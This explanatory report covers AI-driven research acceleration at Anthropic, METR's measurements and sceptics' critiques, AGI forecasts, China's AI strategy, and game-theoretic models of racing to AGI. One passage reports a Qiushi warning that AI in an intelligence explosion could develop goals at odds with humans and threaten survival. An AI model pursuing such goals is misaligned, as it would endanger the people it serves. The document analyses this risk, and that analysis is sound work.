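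The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is almost certainly correct, but it does not yet have formal recognition. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct, Mint reported in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls this as close to a confirmation as anyone can offer for now. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

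Mathematicians don't yet understand all of the proof either, and Alpöge admits that he doesn't. Their understanding may improve, because Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He also reports that Anthropic and Google have since produced other new proofs.

The result is strong evidence that AI can contribute at the top of an intellectual field. But Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered it toward certain lines of attack, according to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), though he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Mathematics is also unusually favorable to AI because software such as Lean can check every step of a proof. Lawyers and managers have no equivalent, and neither do scientists who have to wait for experiments.

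### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building AI. He gave this as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. METR was already partway through an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, with access to scores for unreleased models, data on training and interviews with staff.

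METR estimated in a November 5 report that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be between 1.3 and three times the earlier rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This result depends partly on including unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

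Something other than AI could have caused Anthropic's faster pace, but METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the effects of the different causes simply add up, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree or a research breakthrough might have started it but can't explain why it has lasted.

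Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment.

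There are other explanations for the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that much of it appears to come from faster growth in spending and other inputs. He adds that much of Anthropic's progress came from catching up with its competitors. METR acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. It also says the index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

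Anthropic's earlier statements were more cautious. The company has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it said it did not believe its models had reached that point. The system card for Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not present herself as an author of the report, reads it as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

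In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

A 12-fold gain for individuals could still mean only a twofold gain for the company. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, for example, the company would move about twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the company would move only 2.2 times as fast. Any further gain would have to come from the remaining 45%, which might include waiting for experiments to run and deciding which ones to run.

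Experiments on single tasks give mixed evidence. In a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This is a large gain between model generations, but progress on this task is easy to measure by timing the script.

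METR found much less when it let agents work alone on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. It then gave six models budgets of up to $10,000 per run, starting from a version that volunteers had already improved dozens of times. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the models were better value than people only up to a budget of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved the record by about 1% and 1.5%. Both are now out of date, so newer models might do considerably better.

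AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, but mostly as an assistant. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion. It changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

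### The sceptics' case

One objection is that succeeding half the time is a low bar. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that reliability is the central problem with generative AI and that METR's graph doesn't address it. Opus 4.5 is a good example of the problem. On METR's original set of tasks, its horizon was four hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If METR's curve holds at higher success rates, the horizon at 95% would be about two minutes.

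METR replies that horizons at 50% and 80% reliability have grown at very similar rates, so it expects the same at higher reliability. If so, requiring more reliability delays the dates without stopping the trend. For Mythos Preview, the same calculation gives a 95% horizon of roughly 50 minutes, a little over four doublings short of its 50% horizon. That is a delay of about 17 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 30 months if it doubles every seven. These figures are rough because METR doesn't have enough short tasks to measure high reliability directly.

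Another objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer scores all of them, that none involves working with other agents, and that mistakes rarely have serious consequences. He also says the sample of people METR timed is very small and biased. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that models do worse on messier ones. The people it times are new to each task, so they are slower than someone who already knows the project.

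Naam has the best data on this point. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often their models succeed at real tasks inside the companies. The models succeed 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, even after Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. METR's use of newcomers might explain a factor of up to ten, but the benchmark estimates would still be three or four times longer.

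A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If performance on real work and on benchmarks both double every four months, real work lags by only about 20 months. Naam's more serious claim is that performance on real work grows more slowly. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, dates projected from benchmarks are a poor guide to when AI could do a researcher's job.

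The record covers only four months at one company, though, and OpenAI changed its method in November. Its researchers may also give models harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Still, other evidence supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI tested six models, including the top two on its own capability index, on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

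### What forecasters expect

The forecasts below are medians, so each forecaster thinks that arrival is about as likely before the date as after it.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | A system passes a fixed set of tests | October 2027, at one point |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | mid-2028 |
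| Metaculus, "general" AI | A system passes a harder set of tests, including robotics | July 2032 |
| AI Impacts, every task | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | Engineers could build machines that do any occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

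Kokotajlo's date comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved it earlier from late 2029. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved its forecasts slightly earlier again. His milestone covers only one occupation, which suits AI unusually well. Someone could accept his date and still expect AI to take decades to match professionals in every field.

Different definitions alone probably explain a gap of several years, as the two Metaculus dates suggest. They are less likely to explain why Metaculus users expect "general" AI 18 years before the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AGI. The institute's definition is broader, but only Metaculus requires robotics. The experts' true midpoint is also later than 2050, because they give a 20% chance that AGI won't arrive this century. Wording probably accounts for much of the 56-year gap at AI Impacts.

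Most of the remaining spread in forecasts comes from disagreement about what will hold AI back. Compute might, because an AI researcher with a hundred ideas still has to wait for chips to test them. Reliability might too, but the arithmetic above suggests it would delay AGI by only a year or two, unless the trend is much slower for real work. The largest disagreement is probably about feedback. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer at once, and badly when success is hard to define or slow to confirm, as with a new drug that may take years to test in patients. People who think skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to everything else can reasonably expect AGI around 2030, while those who think each field needs its own slow feedback have good reason to expect it decades later.

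Company leaders tend to give early dates for AGI. OpenAI says it is making "strong progress" toward an AI researcher by March 2028. Common Dreams reports that after the Riemann announcement, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". Executives benefit when investors believe AGI is close, but they have also seen models that the public hasn't.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

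Forecasters have often underestimated how well AI would do on tests, and some have been too confident about what the results would mean for ordinary work.

Kokotajlo has one of the longer forecasting records. In 2021 he described what AI would look like in 2026, and Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says he got most of it right. But AI beat people at the game Diplomacy in late 2022, three years earlier than he predicted, and the rise in AI propaganda he expected did not come. Alexander is not a neutral judge, because he helped Kokotajlo write the scenario *AI 2027*.

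*AI 2027*, published in 2025, forecast progress that was too fast on one measure and too slow on another. According to Naam, its fast scenario predicted that models would by now complete tasks that take people months, while even a generous estimate puts the current limit at tasks that take 30 to 40 hours. But Mowshowitz calculates that a doubling in the speed of Anthropic's research puts the company several months ahead of the scenario.

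Other forecasters who follow the field closely have been too cautious. Cotra published her predictions for 2026 on January 14, but by the next month her software engineering forecasts already seemed much too conservative to her (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up research only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

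Sceptics have a mixed record too. In 2025, Second Thoughts argued that METR's first study was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts, but the time horizon has since grown faster than the study's rate of doubling every seven months. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, published in May 2025, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis dismissed a prediction that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most messy cognitive tasks longer than an hour. Models easily passed one hour on METR's tidy tasks, but Naam's figures suggest that Marcus and Davis were right about messy ones, at least if a reasonable job means succeeding 80% of the time.

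## Is China racing for the same goal?

The heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, but the Chinese government's plans are mostly about getting AI used throughout the economy. American analysts disagree about what this means. Some think Beijing and its companies are pursuing AGI and will take the lead if the United States slows down. Others think China wants AI in its factories, hospitals and phones, and that the AGI race is mainly a Silicon Valley idea. So far, the public evidence suggests that the government is mainly pursuing adoption, and it increasingly suggests that the companies are racing to build AGI.

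In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", according to Lovely's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. OpenAI has claimed that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030", according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*. American companies benefit when people believe such claims because they use them to argue against regulation, The Wire China points out. Concern about Chinese AI also came from outside the companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the 2022 chip controls partly to officials such as Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford.

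### What China's plans contain

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its AI Plus plan in August 2025. The plan aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to a Foreign Policy article that the Azerbaijani outlet Minval relayed in Russian. According to the article, it is unclear what "penetration" means. If buying a phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could meet the targets without changing how its factories work.

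The five-year plan for 2026–2030, which the legislature passed in March 2026, makes AI Plus a top national priority, according to The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). The plan also says China will "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", as Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) puts it in English. That wording doesn't commit the government to a date or a method. The newsletter *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* calls this the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo study session in 2023.

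A commenter in the forum thread *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that the phrase takes up less than half a sentence in about 140 pages. It is also ambiguous, because the Chinese term can mean either artificial general intelligence or just general-purpose AI, which today's chatbots arguably already are. Xinhua's translation shows how state media present the phrase to foreigners, but the drafters may have meant something looser. Elsewhere in the plan, the government made a much firmer promise to take "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum computing and other fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, thinks that promise is mainly about semiconductors.

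The translation problem also weakens the most detailed case that China is racing for AGI, the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. The think tank argues that AGI was an implicit aim in 2017 and has since become an explicit policy goal. Some of its evidence is strong. In 2020 the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed a new institute to build agents with core human cognitive abilities, and in 2023 the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI". But Jamestown also cites "general AI" competitions in Inner Mongolia and Anhui. These were contests in practical applications, so the organizers probably just meant large models. It also cites a 2018 speech by Xi Jinping, though it admits that Xi did not use the term.

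Jamestown argues more broadly, and correctly, that adoption and frontier research support each other, so a government can want both. Adoption targets alone therefore can't show that Beijing has no interest in AGI. A subsidy for humanoid robots could likewise be industrial policy, AGI research or both. *Wuhan’s AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) finds that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring "embodied" routes to AGI as an alternative to relying on large models.

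### What Chinese leaders say

Xi clearly thinks AI is important. In April 2025 he told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in it. In January 2026 he called it an "epoch-making technological transformation" and urged a whole-of-nation effort, but warned provincial governments against reckless spending, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026). In September his state security minister, Chen Yixin, described AI as the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). These statements are about AI in general, and a government could try to win that contest with chips and factories.

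In mid-November 2026, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, came closer to Silicon Valley's way of thinking when it warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that some readers may take this as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy. The warning does suggest that Party theorists have begun to take Good's idea of an intelligence explosion seriously, but it does not show whether that would make a government race or hold back.

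Some company leaders are more direct about AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Chan's Brookings article, *China is running multiple AI races*, names Wu and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as exceptions in an industry that rarely talks about AGI as a turning point in history. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had earlier predicted that AGI would not arrive before 2034.

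There are more exceptions now. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, wants to build AGI. *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026) treats this as a sign of a shift. According to jacquesthibs, Yao calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", and Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies seem to have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. However, Wu talks about both.

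Some of this talk is marketing. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai, where the joke is that it is "all about bubbles". She suggests defining AGI and specifying whose views are in question before asking whether China takes it seriously.

### Several races at once

Chan (2026) distinguishes the Chinese government's goal from that of some Chinese companies. He told the House committee on China in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a general-purpose technology that improves many industries. He says that policymakers and most of the industry are running their own races in efficiency, in adoption and in bringing AI into the physical world. China is also trying to become self-sufficient in chips.

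In the efficiency race, Chinese developers try to get more out of each chip. Many of their models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and Alibaba stores its models' numbers at lower precision, which can halve the memory they need. In the adoption race, companies give models away and sell services around them. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. The physical race includes robots, cars and phones. Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and ByteDance and ZTE launched a phone whose assistant can operate apps by itself, although such phones have had trouble accessing WeChat.

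Efficiency is the least convincing of these as a separate race. A company that gets more capability out of each chip also moves closer to the frontier, whatever its goal. A Chinese company could therefore reach AGI while trying to build a better product for factories. An American official worried about falling behind would care less about the company's motives than about how fast it was advancing.

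An August 2026 CNAS report reaches a conclusion between the two readings. It considers four interpretations of whether and how far China is pursuing AGI, and finds that the country's approach is probably a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and it might never become one.

We would expect such a mixture if different people in China want different things. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes many companies competing mainly with one another. MiniMax earns about 70% of its revenue from selling model access abroad, while Zhipu earns more than 60% from installing models on customers' own machines. He argues that even their habit of publishing model weights came from this competition, not from a national strategy. However, he accepts that the state can still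 direct these companies when it thinks critical national interests are at stake, so they might lose their independence if Beijing decided that AGI was such an interest.

### Is China ahead in adoption?

VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes China as "obsessed with state control and adoption". Many observers assume that China is winning on adoption. The former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd said in October that it was many steps ahead in applying AI in the real economy. A Foreign Affairs article from November 2026, which Minval published in Russian, argues that the United States has the decisive advantage in adoption too.

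The article mainly argues that AI spreads through software organizations already use. American companies use cloud services more than twice as much as Chinese ones, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large. When small Chinese hospitals tried to use DeepSeek's model, they found they had no systems to collect and process the data it needed. Many rural Chinese hospitals still keep patient records on paper, while 95% of American doctors use electronic ones. The article also argues that central planning can slow adoption. For example, AI Plus lists "global cooperation" among its priorities, and local officials who follow it closely might move money away from fields where AI already works.

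Much of this evidence concerns the conditions for adoption, not adoption itself, and some of it is old, such as a 2022 ranking of countries' cloud services. The United States is strongest in software, whereas China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots, according to Graylin. Many industrial robots use little AI, however.

The surveys compared in CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* do not show a Chinese lead in AI use per person either. McKinsey found in March 2025 that use was almost equal, at 56% in Greater China and 57% in North America. In November 2025 Microsoft estimated that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, against 26.3% in the United States. China would still have more users on Microsoft's figures, about 150 million to America's 58 million. The share of people using AI is the better guide to how much it is changing an economy, though the number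 of users matters more to companies selling to them.

Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, using data from 2020, ranked China 14th in the world at inventing technology and 47th at adopting it, according to *China and America are racing to develop the best AI* (2025). That lag is consistent with the view that China is prioritizing adoption, since it gives the government a good reason to do so.

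### Unwilling or unable?

Chinese spending looks small for a country racing to AGI. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, by Chan's figures. State-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to a New York Times report that the Greek site Enikos relayed. American private investment in AI was $285 billion in 2025 alone. But low spending is weak evidence about what China wants, because a country that wants AGI may still spend little if it can't buy enough chips.

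American Affairs suggests that China may focus on open models and applications because it believes in that approach, and warns against assuming that it is settling for second best. The timing of government policy supports this. Internet Plus dates from 2015 and the first national AI plan, which Chan says aimed to bring AI into industry and public services, from 2017, both years before the chip controls of 2022. The controls explain more of what companies do. Chan says they pursue efficiency "largely out of necessity", and several have gone to great lengths to rent American chips abroad.

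The best evidence about the Chinese government's priorities is its response when Washington relaxed controls on Nvidia's H200 chip. Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers, according to Brookings. Graylin wrote in spring 2026 that remarks by the US commerce secretary suggested no H200s had been sold to China. Beijing would be very unlikely to turn away chips if it expected AGI within two or three years and thought the winner would dominate. It might do so if it expected AGI in the late 2030s, because it would have time to build its own supply. The import limits are therefore stronger evidence that Beijing does not expect AGI soon than that it lacks interest in AGI.

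Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University raised a similar puzzle at an event in 2025. He said that if he were Xi and believed what American companies say about AI, he would find their lead "nearly intolerable", and he asked why it had not destabilized relations more. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* (2025) answers that Chinese policymakers care much more about putting AI to use soon.

A secret AGI program is harder to rule out. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* warned that the United States and its allies could not monitor Chinese research in enough detail, and Graylin acknowledges that officials may have intelligence the public lacks. Still, large programs are hard to hide. Chan compares China's chip effort to the Manhattan Project, yet reporters have learned about its production targets and a prototype lithography machine in a Shenzhen laboratory. Nobody has found an equivalent program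 for AGI, which is some evidence against a huge one but almost none against a small one.

Analysts can also make the opposite mistake of treating the ability to run a program as proof that one exists. In 1957 the US Air Force looked at what Soviet factories could produce and predicted 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by 1960. According to the Foreign Policy article, Washington had already sped up its own missile program by the time the estimates proved wrong.

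Better evidence would come from choices that a chip shortage does not force on China. For example, how a company divides its chips among different uses reveals more about its goals than how many chips it has.

| What to watch | If China is racing but short of chips | If China is aiming at adoption |
|---|---|---|
| How companies divide their chips | Training and experiments come first | Serving customers comes first |
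| Beijing's response when better foreign chips are on sale | It lets companies buy all they can | It protects domestic chipmakers |
| Where the state sends its own chips | To one or two leading developers | To many industries and provinces |
| The best models | Beijing stops companies from publishing the weights | Companies keep publishing them |
| Official targets | Capabilities to reach by a certain date | Levels of use |
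| Leading researchers | They stop publishing | They keep publishing |

Beijing's import limits and its AI Plus targets both fit a strategy focused on adoption. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen 4 closed is weak evidence of a race to AGI, since the company's debate over how to protect its revenue is enough to explain it. An order from Beijing to several companies at once to keep their models closed would be much stronger evidence. CNAS recommends that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI. It would be useful to include how Chinese companies divide their chips between training and serving customers, since that could change well before any official document did.

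## Why would competitors accept a risk that none of them wants?

A competitor that speeds up gets the benefit of arriving earlier, but everyone shares the added danger. If it slows down alone, it gives up some of its chance of winning, and the world may be hardly any safer if its rivals carry on. Each competitor can therefore do what is best for itself and end up taking a risk that all of them would rather have avoided. Economists and AI researchers have modeled this situation mathematically, and most of their models imply that rivalry makes development faster and more dangerous. The models differ on whether the prospect of a worse disaster would make competitors more careful. The answer depends mostly on what a competitor expects to happen if it waits.

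### Two teams and one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

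Suppose two teams each know how capable the other is. The leader would like to take every precaution, but then the runner-up could overtake it by taking fewer. So the leader drops precautions until the runner-up could overtake it only by taking a risk so large that the runner-up would rather lose. The leader still wins, but with less safety than it would have chosen without a rival.

In symbols, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and the other team's success at 1 − *e*. Here *e* is "enmity", or how much a team dislikes the other's victory. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. Let *D* be the leader's advantage in capability. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up has to reduce its own safety to just under *s* − *D*. It would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so that is also its expected payoff.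 If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The leader is secure as long as

*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level it can without being overtaken, which is *D*/*e*, or full safety if *D* is at least as large as *e*. With a lead (*D*) of 0.3 and an enmity (*e*) of 1, the safety level is only 0.3, and the probability of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6, and the probability falls to 40%.

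In the second case, the runner-up would need to cut its safety to 0.3 to overtake, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.3. Losing also gives it 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), so it has nothing to gain by overtaking. If the leader raised its safety to 0.8, the runner-up could win with a safety level of just under 0.5. That beats the 0.4 it would get from losing, so it would overtake.

*D*/*e* is the most safety the leader can sustain, but less safety could also be an equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. This would happen if the runner-up were so reckless that it would regret winning, because the leader would have to match that recklessness. The 40% is therefore the lowest risk in that case.

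A team can have high enmity, *e*, in this model without hating its rival. A company that would lose its investors by coming second has a high *e*, and so does a government that expects a rival's AGI to be used against it. Both teams still count a disaster as the worst outcome, or as equal worst if *e* is 1.

### What the teams know, and how many there are

Competitors rarely know exactly how far apart they are. Armstrong and colleagues therefore also calculate the risk when each team knows only its own capability and when no team knows even that. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. The higher *µ* is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. The table applies their formulas with *µ* = 2.

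| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing. Such a team has to weigh the slightly better chance of winning it would get by reducing safety against the extra risk it would run if it was going to win anyway. With *n* teams, these balance at a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. A leader that knows a rival is just behind has a much stronger reason to reduce safety.

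Full information can sometimes lower the risk, however. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and *µ* = 1, the risk is 42% if both teams know each other's capabilities and 56% if each team knows only its own.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can make the race safer if teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. At *µ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. The risk falls because only weak teams cut corners in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

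*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry as a whole spends more on speed and less on safety. Above a critical market size, firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size. The paper concludes that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments.

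### Racing at an expected loss

It seems irrational to race for something with a negative expected value. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a simple explanation for why a rational player might do it anyway. In Tan's model, two states are deciding whether to deploy AGI. The first to deploy, the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the AGI is aligned and yields a prize worth *V*, of which the other state, the follower, gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each of them *C*. Their expected payoffs are:

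- Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*C* − *I*
- Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*C*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. If the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), leading is better whenever *V* is above *I*/*π*, however bad the catastrophe would be. But the leader's expected payoff is positive only when *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*C*)/*π*. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

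For example, suppose deployment costs 10, the chance of alignment is 80% and a catastrophe would cost each state 100. A state will deploy once the prize is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 37.5. If the prize is worth 30, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower 20, so each state would rather deploy than let the other do it. If a catastrophe would cost 500, the break-even value rises to 137.5 but the states still deploy at 12.5, so the suicide region widens to cover every prize between those two values.

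The result gets worse if each state thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a state puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 75%. Deploying first then has an extra benefit, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", because it prevents a more dangerous deployment by the rival. In the example, this five-point difference halves the smallest prize for which the state will deploy, from 12.5 to 6.25. If the catastrophe would do 500 in harm, the state will deploy even if the prize is worth nothing. Both states can reason this way, although at most one of them can be the safer one. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic used a similar argument when they decided to enter the race.

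In Tan's argument, the harm from a catastrophe cancels out when a state compares deploying with waiting. This depends on the strong assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy with the same chance of failure, so waiting can't reduce the risk. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, the waiting state's payoff would be zero and the harm would no longer cancel out. Tan makes the same point about nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to hold back.

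Abraham, Kavner and Moon reach the opposite conclusion about AGI in a 2025 model that Tan discusses. In their model, mutual restraint is stable when the harm from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the model applies to players who have not started racing, whereas in a race already under way each side should expect the other to accelerate. This is plausible for the last decision before deployment, when two rivals are almost ready and neither trusts the other. It is less convincing for the years of development before that, because each side can watch the other and respond.

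### When rivals can hold back

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model those years of development. Two firms continually choose how fast to advance, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing at full speed). Safety research raises the level of capability that people can handle, but only at a fixed speed, *g*, which is slower than full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above that level, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Pacing means advancing at speed *g*.

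A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. Suppose *α* is 2, *β* is 1, *g* is 0.5 and, for simplicity, the hazard is the same however far capability is ahead of safety. Profits then grow at a rate of 1 if both firms race and 0.5 if both pace. Racing together adds 0.5 to growth, so both firms prefer it if the hazard is below 0.5.

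A leader that expects its rival to race regardless faces a different choice. If it slows to the safe pace, it alone gives up growth, and the cost is *α*(1 − *g*), or 1. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 1. There are therefore three possibilities:

| Hazard | In general | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Pacing can't last, because either firm gains by racing |
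| 0.5 to 1 | Between the two limits | They may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing is an equilibrium, and always racing is not |

Between 0.5 and 1, both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, a small loss but enough to make racing the better choice.

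In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, a firm that trusts its rival to pace has no reason to race, so the problem is how to establish that trust. People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, but the label is wrong in this range. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so trust would not help. A forum post from August 2026, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, also rejects the label.

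A higher hazard favors pacing in this model, the opposite of Tan's result, because here a leader can reduce the danger by slowing down and each firm can respond to the other. Faster progress in safety and greater patience also favor pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can sustain pacing with a simple threat that if either one stops pacing, both will race forever.

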